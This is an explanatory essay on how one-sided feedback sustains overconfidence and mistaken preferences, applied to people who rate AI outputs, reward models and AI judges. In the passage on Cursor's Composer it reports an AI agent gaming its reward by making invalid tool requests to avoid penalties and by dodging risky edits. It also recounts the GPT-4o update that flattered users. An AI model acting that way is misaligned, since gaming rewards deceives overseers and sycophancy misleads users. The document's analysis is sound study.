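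Overconfidence had two causes in this experiment. People became less accurate when they couldn't see the result of the option they rejected, and good results kept their confidence high. When people couldn't see the rejected option's result but were losing money, they were well calibrated on average.

### Do the findings hold up?

Eighteen people is a small sample, and the 14-point figure has a standard error of nearly four points. Ting and colleagues combined the experiment with five others, for a total of 108 participants. People were less confident on losses than on gains in all six experiments, without being reliably less accurate. They also tended to respond more slowly on losses, and may have taken their own slowness as a sign of doubt. But in one experiment the team managed to remove the difference in speed, and the difference in confidence remained.

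The published coefficients also make it possible to compare chosen-only and full feedback separately in each of the six experiments. On gains, average confidence under the two kinds of feedback never differed by more than about two points, and it was higher with full feedback in some experiments and lower in others. Accuracy was higher with full feedback in every experiment, though in three of them the difference could have been due to chance.

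A separate team gave the two kinds of feedback to different people. In *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning* (Barakchian, Vahabie and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2022), 35 participants saw only the result of the option they chose and 42 saw the results of both options. During learning, the first group chose the better option 76% of the time and the second group 88%. Participants then made further choices without feedback and rated their confidence. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, and those who had seen only chosen results were, if anything, a little less confident. This agrees with the finding that missing results affect accuracy more than confidence, but the groups' accuracy was closer on the choices they rated, at 88% and 92%.

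In *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* (2023), Ting, Salem-Garcia and colleagues repeated the symbol task with 40 people in a brain scanner. Averaged over all conditions, participants were neither overconfident nor underconfident. They were overconfident on gains with chosen-only feedback, though the statistical evidence for this was modest. Full feedback and losses both reduced overconfidence, as before.

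Ting and colleagues also compared several models of how people treat the result they can't see. In the best-fitting model, people assume it is the opposite of the result they do see. If the chosen symbol pays €1, they learn as if the other had paid 10 cents. Barakchian and colleagues similarly found that their data fitted a model in which a good result for the chosen option lowers the value of the rejected one. Both findings come from fitting models to choices, so they are less direct evidence than the art dealers' stated estimates, but they support the same conclusion.

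The losses in accuracy are much larger here than in the experiments by Elwin and by Stewart, probably in part because the tasks differ. A person who judges companies can learn a rule from the ones she selects, such as "a large staff is a good sign", and apply it to any company. Participants can't infer the result for one abstract symbol from the result for another, though people tend to guess that it is the opposite. Participants who see only the results of their choices also get half as many results over the same number of trials as those who see both. And someone who is unlucky with the better symbol at the start may avoid it and never discover her mistake, a problem that Jerker Denrell and James March described in 2001.

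The programmer's task is probably somewhere between the two. She can learn from merged patches that changes to shared code often cause trouble, and use this to judge any patch. But if she is trying to find out which of two unfamiliar agents is better, her task is closer to choosing between symbols.

### Why feedback doesn't cure overconfidence

Participants in the symbol experiments saw a result after every choice, so they had many chances to notice that they were less accurate than they thought, but they stayed overconfident. In *Linking confidence biases to reinforcement-learning processes*, Salem-Garcia and colleagues (2023) argue that this happens because people learn from results in a biased way and then base their confidence on what they have learned.

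Part of the bias is "confirmatory updating", where people learn more from results that support their choice than from results that count against it. Suppose someone is estimating how often her chosen symbol wins. After a win she moves her estimate 30% of the way up to 100%, but after a loss she moves it only 10% of the way down to zero. (These rates are for illustration.) If the symbol really wins half the time, her estimate will settle at around 75%, where a win raises it by 7.5 points and a loss lowers it by the same amount. More experience won't bring the estimate down to 50%, because she gives losses less weight than wins.

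*The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, a review article, reports that this asymmetry generally appears in such tasks across contexts and species, and produces over-optimistic expectations. People who see both results also tend to give more weight to those that support their choice, so the asymmetry is not limited to people who see only the results of their choices.

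The other part of the explanation, according to Salem-Garcia and colleagues, is that people give too much weight to the value of the option they chose when they judge how confident to be. They therefore feel surer when they think one symbol wins 75% of the time and the other 70% than when they think the figures are 35% and 30%. They should be about equally unsure in both cases, because the difference between the options is the same. The researchers also found that people whose choices showed stronger learning biases tended to have more biased confidence, as one would expect if those learning biases lead to it.

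This is the closest these experiments come to what Einhorn and Hogarth assumed. People become more confident when the options they choose turn out well, even if they are no better at telling which option is best. The programmer would make a similar mistake if she took good patches as proof of her good judgment. If agents improve until nearly all their patches work, she might become more confident in her choices even though they would matter less.

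That last step is an extrapolation, because the experiments compared winning money with losing it, which is not quite the same as a programmer's patches working 90% of the time instead of 60%. Lebreton and colleagues also leave open whether losses simply lower confidence or make people judge it more carefully. Their participants already tended to be overconfident, so either effect would have brought their confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

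### What misplaced confidence can cost

Overconfidence about a choice does no harm if the person would have made the same choice anyway, but it can if it stops her from changing her mind. Lebreton and colleagues tested this in a third experiment, with 48 new participants who saw only the results of the symbols they chose. In half of the pairs, the worse symbol became the better one halfway through. Participants knew that this might happen.

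In the second half of the task, participants did better on gains than on losses in the pairs that stayed the same. This advantage disappeared in the pairs that had swapped, where they did slightly better on losses, though that difference could have been due to chance. The researchers interpret this to mean that high confidence helps people stick with a good choice while the situation is stable, but makes them slower to notice when it has changed.

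Something similar could happen to a programmer who has settled on one of two agents. If a much better version of the other agent comes out, she will find out only if she merges some of its patches, and the surer she is of her preference, the less often she will do so. The experiment gives this some support, but it showed only that the advantage of gains depended on whether the pair had swapped, not that the most confident individuals were the slowest to adapt.

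### How the three worries compare

The evidence is strongest for wrong beliefs about the rejected option. The studies of paintings and cards had more than 800 participants in total, and two research teams found the bias in quite different tasks. The average effect was modest, a shift of about six or seven percentage points in what people chose, and some participants leaned the other way. But the table of the programmer's possible assumptions shows that she would think she was an expert while choosing at random, even if she believed that half of the deleted patches would have worked, when the true figure is 90%.

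Selective feedback poses a real risk of worse choices when people have to learn about each option separately and have seen few results. The risk is smaller when people have had a lot of practice and can learn a general rule. The studies by Elwin and by Stewart do not support the idea that selective feedback always ruins judgment.

In experiments, seeing only the results of their own choices doesn't seem to make people more confident than seeing the results of every option, but it can make them less accurate without making them less confident. This overconfidence was clear only when the results were gains, and the main evidence comes from small samples and a group of researchers who often work together. Every participant also got some feedback, so the experiments can't show whether seeing only chosen results is worse for calibration than seeing no results, which is the usual situation for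 paid raters.

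## Which mistaken preferences does experience correct, and which does it leave in place?

The programmer can prefer the wrong kind of patch because she overrates the kind she merges or underrates the kind she deletes. Suppose every pair contains a rewrite and a small fix, and that rewrites work 60% of the time and small fixes 80%. If she always merges the rewrite, she will eventually learn that rewrites work about 60% of the time, whatever she believed at the start. But she will get no results that could change her opinion of small fixes.

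| Her first estimate for rewrites | Her estimate for small fixes | Her estimate for rewrites after many results | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 60% | Switches to small fixes |
| 90% | 50% | 60% | Keeps merging rewrites |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | Keeps merging rewrites |

Experience corrects her estimate for rewrites in the first two rows, but it changes her preference only in the first. She gives up her mistaken preference only if she believes the kind she rejects succeeds more often than the kind she chooses actually does. In the last row, her estimate for rewrites was correct from the start, so experience doesn't change it, and she still loses 20 working patches in every 100 pairs.

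### The hot stove effect

Psychologists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the name to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot one again, but won't jump on a cold one either. The cat is right to avoid hot stoves, but she can't learn that cold ones are safe because she no longer jumps on any stove.

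Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, turned the remark into a theory of learning. They show that learners who simply repeat what has worked will act as if they were averse to risk and resistant to change, because they drop options that at first look worse than they are. Observers often attribute this behaviour in people and organisations to temperament or culture.

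The bias is strongest against risky and new options. An option whose results vary widely is more likely to start with a very bad one, and a new option has no earlier successes to offset a bad start. A programmer might therefore give up on a newly released agent after one broken patch, but forgive the same failure in an agent she has used for a year.

### Two kinds of patch that are equally good

A learner doesn't need any prejudice to end up with a false preference. Suppose that rewrites and small fixes both work 60% of the time. A programmer merges one of each, and from then on always merges the kind with the better record, choosing at random if the records are equal. The chance that one of her first two patches works and the other fails is

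$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48$$

If the rewrite worked and the small fix failed, small fixes have a record of 0%. Rewrites already have one success, so their record can never fall that low, and she never merges a small fix again. Among 100 programmers who follow this rule, the averages are:

| First two results | Programmers | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| One works and one fails | 48 | They never try the loser again |
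| Both fail | 16 | They settle for good on whichever kind works first |
| Both work | 36 | They use both kinds again, at least for a while |

After two patches, nearly half of the programmers permanently prefer one of two equally good options, and another 16 soon will. The favourite's record starts too high, at 100%, and falls to about 60% as results accumulate, while the alternative's starts too low, at 0%, and stays there. Each of these programmers ends up thinking her favourite is 60 points better, when the true difference is zero.

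The mistake doesn't hurt the programmers as long as small fixes and rewrites work equally often, though it would mislead a reward model trained on one such programmer's choices. But if small fixes work 80% of the time and rewrites 60%, then in 12 cases out of 100 the first small fix fails and the first rewrite works, and those programmers permanently prefer rewrites, which fail twice as often.

The same people would do much better if they saw both results in every pair. If those results were independent, the records of two equally good kinds of response would typically differ by about 7 percentage points after 100 pairs and 2 points after 1,000, and the kind with the better record would change from time to time. When small fixes are better by 20 points, only about one programmer in 1,000 would still have a better record for rewrites after 100 pairs.

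Occasional exploration achieves some of this. Suppose a programmer whose first small fix failed still merges a small fix in one pair out of ten. After 100 more pairs she will have about ten new results for small fixes, and if six of them are successes, their recorded success rate rises from 0% to 55%. She loses nothing by doing this if the two kinds work equally often. If small fixes worked only 40% of the time, she would end up with about two fewer working patches from the ten trials.

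Denrell and March describe less deliberate protections. Learners try risky and new options more often when they adapt slowly or imprecisely, or when they remember past results less reliably. A programmer who had forgotten which kind failed first would try both again. But the same tendencies make learners more likely to persist with bad options, so a learner who wants to avoid wrongly rejecting good options must accept more failures from bad ones.

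### Trying something less often

Most people don't avoid a disliked option completely. A firm that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when it can't fill its posts. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains when avoidance is only partial. If a learner takes a larger second sample when the first one was good, her average across both samples will be too low in expectation.

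Suppose an agent's patches work 60% of the time. The programmer merges one patch. If it works, she merges ten more, and if it fails, she merges only one more.

- If the first patch works, she can expect about 7 successes in 11 patches, or 64%.
- If the first patch fails, she can expect 0.6 successes in 2 patches, or 30%.

The agent's first patch works 60% of the time, and she then sees ten more, which dilute the lucky start. The other 40% of the time the first patch fails, and that failure makes up half of her evidence. The success rate she records for the agent therefore averages about 50%, ten points below the true rate, even though she has counted every result correctly.

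Denrell's example uses payoffs that follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each learner sees two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive and one more if it is negative. The learners' final averages have a mean of −0.141, and about 59% of them are negative. Multiplying the standard deviation by five also multiplies the average error by five, which fits the bias against risky options that Denrell and March described. The error disappears in the long run if learners keep sampling.

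The bias also reverses if she samples more after bad results. If the programmer tests ten more patches after a first failure but only one more after a first success, the success rate she records for the agent will average about 70%, ten points too high. So a person who tests more after failures than after successes will tend to overrate what she uses.

Even among perfectly rational learners, more than half end up with a below-average opinion of the option. Denrell considers Bayesians, who start with a reasonable range of expectations and give small samples less weight. On average, their beliefs are neither too high nor too low, but 53% had a below-average opinion in one simulation and 58% did in another with noisier payoffs. This happens because good opinions rest on more evidence and so can be more extreme, while bad ones are common but mild. The Bayesians with low opinions are also less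 confident in them.

The programmer could copy this last feature. If she began by thinking that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely for small fixes, then after one failed, there would still be a 16% chance that they work more than 60% of the time. She should therefore be no more than 84% sure that rewrites, which she knows work 60% of the time, are better. Her preference is a reasonable guess, but she shouldn't become surer of it each time a rewrite works, even after a thousand more, because rewrites give her no evidence about small fixes.

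### An experiment on trusting strangers

*Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) tested whether one-sided feedback keeps people too suspicious of others. The feedback is one-sided because people who trust someone untrustworthy discover their mistake, while people who refuse to trust someone honest usually don't.

The experiment used a trust game, and Dean's *The Trust Gap* describes the game and reports the main figures. Each of 120 participants had €7.50 and could keep it or hand it to a stranger. If the participant handed it over, it grew to €30, and the stranger could return half or keep everything. Handing over the money therefore earns more on average than keeping it if more than half of strangers would share.

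In *Trust as a personal resource* (Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, 2026), participants watched short videos of 56 strangers and decided whether to trust each one. One group never learned what any stranger had decided, a second learned it only for the strangers they trusted (chosen-only feedback), and a third learned it for every stranger. All participants estimated the share of trustworthy strangers before and after the videos.

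Participants thought that 52% of the strangers would share, but the true figure was 80%. People with full feedback raised their estimate to 71%, and they handed over the money 70% of the time. People in the other two groups did not notice they had been too suspicious. Fetchenhauer and colleagues write that the bias "vanished" with full feedback, but an estimate of 71% leaves about a third of the original gap. The 2010 article more cautiously reports reduced cynicism.

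This experiment is especially useful because, unlike the experiments with symbols, it included a group that received no feedback. Participants who received chosen-only feedback corrected their belief about other people no more than that group did. However, the experimenters measured how trustworthy participants thought strangers were, not how sure participants were that they could pick the honest ones.

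It isn't obvious why people with chosen-only feedback learned so little. Every video showed a different stranger, so one bad experience didn't stop them from trying the next. Suppose, for illustration, that a participant trusted 35 of the 56 strangers and saw 28 of them share the money. In her own results, 80% of the people she trusted would have deserved her trust. To keep believing that only half of strangers are honest, she would have to assume that all 21 people she turned away would have kept the money. Her experience would be accurate, and her error would be in how she imagined the cases she hadn't seen, as with the people who judged companies. So the hot stove effect and imagined results can work together.

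The experiment shows that one-sided feedback can leave a mistake in place. It can't show that such feedback made people suspicious to begin with, since their estimates were already low when they arrived. The mistake is common. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that in each of 51 seminars, senior managers of an international bank underestimated by at least 15% how many people would share.

Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer report in *Trust versus Rationality* that people trust strangers more often than their stated expectations would justify. In one study with a similar game, participants thought on average that a partner had a 45% chance of sharing, but wanted a 62% chance of winning before they would accept an equivalent gamble. By their own answers, only 30% should have trusted their partner, but 64% did. Dunning and colleagues think that people feel they ought to trust, partly because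 refusing would insult the other person. People who trust out of politeness therefore test some of their low opinions of others. A programmer has no such reason to merge a patch she distrusts, so she may learn even less about the kinds she rejects.

A programmer may learn more if somebody else decides which AI agent she uses. Denrell (2005) argues in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* that bad first impressions of people last longer than good ones because we avoid people we dislike, but that bad impressions are more likely to change if we meet the person often regardless. Similarly, if her employer makes her use an unpopular agent for a month, the programmer has to keep using it even if she dislikes it at first.

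### From a preference to what the model produces

So far, the programmer has still been offered the kind of patch she rejected, so she could have changed her mind at any time. RLHF can take that opportunity away. If raters prefer rewrites, training makes the language model produce more of them, so when developers collect new comparisons from the updated model, fewer of the pairs contain a small fix.

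How quickly this happens depends on the training. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from where it started, and a number written β sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best compromise between the scores and the penalty, the ratio of rewrites to small fixes changes as follows:

$$\text{new ratio} = \text{old ratio} \times e^{(r_{\text{rewrite}} - r_{\text{fix}})/\beta}$$

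Suppose raters pick the rewrite in 80% of the pairs that contain one of each. In the Bradley-Terry model this gives rewrites a lead of about 1.4 points, and with β set to 1, each round of training multiplies the ratio by four. If the model starts by producing equal numbers of both kinds, each round starts from the previous round's model and raters' tastes don't change, 100 pairs will look like this:

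| Rounds of training | Small fixes as a share of responses | Pairs with one of each | Small fixes that users choose and see in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 35 |
| 1 | 20% | 32 | 10 |
| 2 | 6% | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 3 | Fewer than 1 |

The last column includes pairs in which both responses are small fixes, so the user has to choose one. One rater in five preferred the small fix throughout, but after three rounds almost nobody was seeing how small fixes turn out. A smaller β would produce the same result in fewer rounds.

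The loop also makes it harder to correct the opposite mistake, which is to prefer rewrites that turn out to disappoint their users. In the table at the start of this section, a programmer who noticed the problem could go back to choosing small fixes. But when both responses on her screen are rewrites, she can only choose the better rewrite. Because scores are relative, comparisons among rewrites can't lower the score of rewrites as a whole. She may know that the model has become worse but have no way to express it through her choices. Paid raters normally don't see any results, so they can't correct either mistake by experience.

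Only part of this loop is established for language models. RLHF makes preferred kinds of response more common by design. The rest is inferred from the method and from Denrell's results on learners in general, which suggest that a mistaken preference could remove a better kind of response and that later raters would then be unable to correct the mistake. The figures in the table are calculated, not measured from any model.

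Developers and users can also interrupt the loop. Developers can start each round from the original model instead of the latest one, or include responses from older models and other companies' models in the comparisons. A user who wants a small fix can ask for one, which the model may still be able to write even if it rarely does so unprompted. These measures let people see the rejected kind of response again, but someone still has to choose one before anyone sees how it works in use.

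### Can other raters supply the missing results?

Developers train on the choices of many people, who may not all make the same mistake. In the example with two equally good kinds of patch, about 24 of 100 programmers settle on rewrites after their first two patches and 24 on small fixes. Neither group learns anything more about the kind it rejected, but together they have many results for both, which show that each kind works 60% of the time. Their preferences cancel out, so a reward model trained on all of them would score the two kinds about equally.

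Pooling works even if one kind of patch is better. If small fixes work 80% of the time and rewrites 60%, about 32 programmers settle on small fixes after the first two patches and 12 on rewrites. The 12 may never discover their mistake, but the larger group is right. Differences in taste also help, because programmers who like short patches will keep merging small fixes even if the first one turns out badly, and the others could learn from their results.

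This is a good reply to the worry that bad luck misleads individual raters, but it is weaker when raters influence each other. If the 100 programmers keep one shared record and all follow it, there is a 48% chance that the first two patches anyone merges will settle the matter for the whole group. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) call the equivalent problem in shared valuations a "Collective Hot Stove Effect". Denrell explains how this happens with online reviews. People avoid products with poor reviews, and reviews come from buyers, so a bad rating lasts longer than a good one.

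Pooling also can't help with a dislike that everyone shares, because then nobody has any results for small fixes. Even where tastes differ, a developer who records only which patch people preferred will learn how popular small fixes are, but not how often they work. To benefit from pooling, the developer also has to collect results while the model still produces both kinds of patch.

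## Do these findings apply to people who rate AI outputs, and to AI judges?

In most of the experiments, people chose repeatedly among a few options and soon learned how their choices had turned out. Paid raters of AI responses almost never learn this. Users do, but often weeks later. Companies mostly record what users liked when they got the response. What an AI judge learns depends on the information its developer gives it.

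### How developers check paid raters

A developer who doesn't know which response would have turned out better can still check whether a rater agrees with other people. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains about 170,000 pairs of chatbot responses, each with one rater's preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers and its raters agreed only about 63% of the time.

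Agreement is poor evidence of accuracy. Two raters who make mistakes independently will agree on about 63% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²) whether each picks the better response 75% of the time or only 25% of the time. If a confident tone misleads them both in the same way, their shared mistakes will make them agree more. A rater who is told only whether her colleagues agreed with her can learn to predict their choices, and become rightly confident that she will match them, without learning anything about what the responses led to.

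Developers can also mix in pairs of responses for which they have already decided which is better. Unless they know how both responses turned out, this only tests whether the rater agrees with another person's judgment.

Some raters also get positive feedback when clients approve their work. Wu recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people do paid online studies, and accepted only those with an approval rate of at least 95%. Clients may approve work because the worker was careful and followed instructions. Raters can't learn from these approvals what a response did for the person who used it.

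The findings on chosen-only feedback don't apply directly to paid raters. Paid raters are more like the people in the trust game who never learned what any stranger had decided and who kept the mistaken belief they started with.

### What companies record about users

Users have more chance to learn, but a company that trains on their choices often collects them before the consequences appear.

In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described one such system. Tab is a feature of the coding tool Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit as she types, and she presses the Tab key to accept it. It handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trained it on which suggestions people accepted. In a simplified example, the system earns a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion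 has a chance *p* of being accepted, the average reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

Training with these rewards therefore favours showing a suggestion only when people would accept it more than a quarter of the time. The real reward was more complicated. The model trained with it made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the code works. A suggestion with a hidden bug gets 0.75 if the programmer accepts it, and a correct suggestion gets −0.25 if she doesn't. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation that logs a rejection if the user hasn't pressed Tab within 10 seconds. What the programmer discovers later can affect training only by changing which suggestions she accepts in the future.

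Cursor's coding agent, Composer, gets feedback that is a little closer to real consequences. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards and produces a new version in about five hours. In a test on users, the training increased how often the agent's edits stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

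An edit staying in the code is a better sign that the edit was good than a key press is, but it still depends on the user's judgment. If she is overconfident about a bad edit and doesn't check it, the edit will stay and look like a good result. The feedback also usually arrives within an hour, too soon to reveal a bug that appears after three weeks. And it covers only what the agent did, so it doesn't show how a different edit would have turned out.

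Composer's training went wrong twice because of missing results. At first, the team discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because these requests avoided a bad reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team fixed the first problem by counting invalid requests as failures and the second by changing the reward. In both cases, the training process treated a missing result as harmless, much as the people who judged companies treated their rejections as correct.

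In a better-known failure, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that flattered ChatGPT users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

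OpenAI had tested the new model on a small number of users before the release. Their ratings, usage and choices in side-by-side comparisons suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the users' response and released it. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and started restoring the old version on Monday.

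A user who hears that her business plan is brilliant can press thumbs-up long before she tries the plan. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The episode shows that training on users' preferences can go wrong when developers collect them before the consequences are known. It doesn't show that users were overconfident, since OpenAI doesn't report measuring that.

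OpenAI's own decision also had one-sided feedback. The company released the update and learned that the testers' unease was justified. If it had held the update back, it would not have had that evidence.

Users don't always learn too little from bad results, though. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people saw an AI system's answers and stated confidence, then learned whether it had been right. When the system was overconfident, a wrong answer changed people's general trust in it more than a right answer did (the estimated learning rates were 0.46 and 0.29). But these people were judging the AI system, not a choice of their own. A programmer might similarly lose faith in an agent after one bad patch but still believe she is good at choosing between patches.

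### How a confident rater could affect training

Most preference labels record only which response the rater preferred. A rater who is 99% sure of a choice and one who is 51% sure of it produce the same label, and it counts equally in training. So if two raters always pick the same responses but one is overconfident, her overconfidence does no extra damage unless it changes something besides the label.

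A rater's overconfidence will affect the reward model if the developer asks how strong her preference is. Suppose she is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of pair but says she is 90% sure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.4 points for the chosen response, and a 90% preference to a lead of 2.2. A reward model trained on her stated confidence would make the gap between the two responses' scores more than five times too large.

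Overconfidence can also make binary labels less accurate, because a rater who feels sure has less reason to check. Imagine that the programmer judges 100 pairs in which one patch works and the other fails. By reading alone she gets 60% right, while running the project's tests exposes the bad patch in half of the pairs. If she tests every pair, she will get 50 right from the tests and 30 of the remaining 50 from reading, or 80 in total. If she feels unsure about only 20 pairs and tests only those, the tests will settle 10 and she will get 54 of the other 90 right, for a total of 64. (This assumes that she is no more accurate when she feels sure.)

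A confident rater may also resist correction, much as confidence seemed to make people slower to adjust when two symbols swapped values. A rater who is certain that longer explanations are better might dismiss a colleague's objection, or keep preferring them after a new model has learned to pad its answers.

An expert's overconfidence could do more harm than an ordinary rater's if the expert writes the guidelines. If the guidelines mistakenly tell 100 raters to prefer the patch with more comments, all 100 will make the same mistake, so their errors won't cancel out. They will also agree more often, which will make the data look better to a developer who checks agreement. Even so, users' votes aren't a safe replacement for experts' judgment. In the GPT-4o case, the experts who sensed a problem were right and the users' ratings were misleading.

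All of this follows from how training works, but researchers don't seem to have measured how much of it happens among raters. The closest experiment tested the more basic question of whether raters know what they chose.

### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

To learn from a result, a rater has to connect it with the choice she made and, ideally, with her reasons. Wu tested whether people can do this even a moment after choosing. The method comes from research on "choice blindness", in which experimenters secretly swap what a person chose for what she rejected and see whether she notices. In the original study, people chose the more attractive of two faces and failed to notice 87% of the swaps.

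In Wu's experiment, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF. After some of their choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to explain why. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants pointed out 18 of these 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none of their four.

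Wu used AI models to sort the explanations by which response they described, and then checked the results:

| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Gave vague praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

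The responses in one pair explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response about the planet Venus, which shines brightly in the morning sky. The page then showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate.

Participants didn't point out 91% of the swaps, but they had not necessarily lost track of their choice each time. In 69 cases, people described the response they had actually chosen, so they seem to have kept some memory of it. Others may have noticed but kept quiet, perhaps because they trusted the website or didn't want to make a fuss. Twenty of the 50 participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine of these described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards despite never having objected to a swap. The clearest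 evidence that people had lost track of their choice is the 42 cases in which they defended the response they had rejected.

The task may also have made swaps unusually hard to spot. Participants saw only one response when they wrote their explanations, whereas professional rating tools often keep both on the screen. But the new page appeared less than a second after they chose, and few raters would remember a choice better after several weeks, when the consequences of a response might become known.

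A rater who doesn't remember which response she chose can hardly learn from how it turned out. The programmer's tools help by recording which patch she merged and when, so she can't easily credit the wrong one. But they don't record why she preferred it. Suppose she merged a patch because its explanation sounded confident, but weeks later she looks at the code and decides that she must have liked its simplicity. If the patch fails, she will become warier of simple patches and keep trusting confident explanations. She could avoid this by writing down her reason when she merges the patch.

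A swap may also create a new preference. Wu points to an earlier experiment with faces in which swaps affected people's later choices. A rater who comes to believe she preferred a certain kind of response might therefore start to prefer it.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu then tested how reward models respond to wrong labels, which is a separate question because the human experiment doesn't show how many labels are wrong. Participants made their choices before the swaps, so a swap they missed left the original label intact. A better sign of unreliable labels is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing preferences only 56.1% of the time.

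To see what errors would do, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in the dataset's 160,800 training pairs and trained two kinds of reward model on the result. Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy by how often it gives the rater's preferred response the higher score in new pairs. This accuracy hardly changed, and the smaller model lost only 4.5 percentage points even with 30% of labels reversed.

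The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain this. Suppose raters prefer response A to response B 80% of the time. If 30% of labels are reversed, the data will favour A in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases. A still scores higher, but by much less. The last column shows Wu's measurements, and the middle two are calculated for this example.

| Labels reversed | Labels that favour A | A's lead in score | Accuracy lost by the smaller reward model |
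|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | None |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

In Wu's experiment, the average lead halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller reward model, and about 33% for the larger one. Commercial reward models are usually even larger, and errors may affect them less. A smaller lead means that training favours the better response less strongly. In the earlier example of rewrites and small fixes, a lead of 0.49 would multiply the ratio by only 1.6 in each round, instead of 4.

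Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels had been reversed, the less the picks improved on a random response, and with half the labels reversed there was no improvement. Yet every reward model gave its own picks higher scores when it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think the selection was working.

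Random errors are the least harmful kind. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two responses were closest in score, the smaller reward model's preference changed on about 40% of new pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random (44%). Reversing the clearest 30% changed its preference on only 23%. Overconfidence can therefore do harm in another way. If raters may skip pairs they can't decide, an overconfident rater will skip fewer of the close ones, where mistakes are likely and wrong labels do the most damage.

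### AI judges and good news

Like a paid rater, an AI judge that compares two responses and then moves on to an unrelated pair gets no information about the results of its choice. It can learn from results if a developer retrains it on them, or if its prompt includes earlier choices and their results. Learning from the prompt without changing the model is called in-context learning.

In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) were the first to find that a language model learning in this way gave more weight to better-than-expected results of its own choices than to worse-than-expected ones. They tested one model, Anthropic's Claude v1.3, on games with slot machines. In each prompt, they listed which machines the model had played and what they had paid, then asked it to choose which of two machines to play next.

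In the first game, the model saw only the results of the machines it chose. The researchers estimated from its choices that a better-than-expected result moved its expectation for a machine 87% of the way towards what the machine had just paid, while a worse-than-expected result moved it only 10% of the way. With these rates, its expectation would average about 74% in the long run for a machine that wins 25% of the time, and about 96% for one that wins 75% of the time. The model would still rank the better machine higher, but it would greatly overestimate both.

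In some rounds of the second game, the model also saw what the other machine would have given. It learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones, the reverse of its bias for the machine it chose. Both biases support the belief that it chose correctly. Seeing both results still helped. By the end, the model was getting about 0.02 points less per choice than the best machine would have given, compared with 0.07 less when it saw only its own results.

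The third game mixed the model's own choices with visits in which, according to the prompt, "someone else" had played. The model again learned more from good news than from bad news about its own choices, at rates of 35% and 8%, but it gave the two equal weight when someone else had chosen. (People behaved similarly in the experiments on which Schubert and colleagues based these games.)

If AI judges work the same way, a developer might reduce the bias by describing a judge's past choices as another judge's. That would be easy to try, but the games are very different from comparing essays or patches. Schubert and colleagues also inferred the learning rates from choices, and they acknowledge that another process might produce the same pattern. For example, a model that just tends to repeat its choices would look as if it were ignoring bad outcomes.

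A gambler can have this bias and still play well. Schubert and colleagues trained small neural networks from scratch to win as much as possible in such games, and the networks developed the same bias while outscoring both Claude and people. A player only has to find the better machine to win. But a judge that also reports how good a response is, or how confident the judge is, needs accurate estimates.

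### Do newer models do the same?

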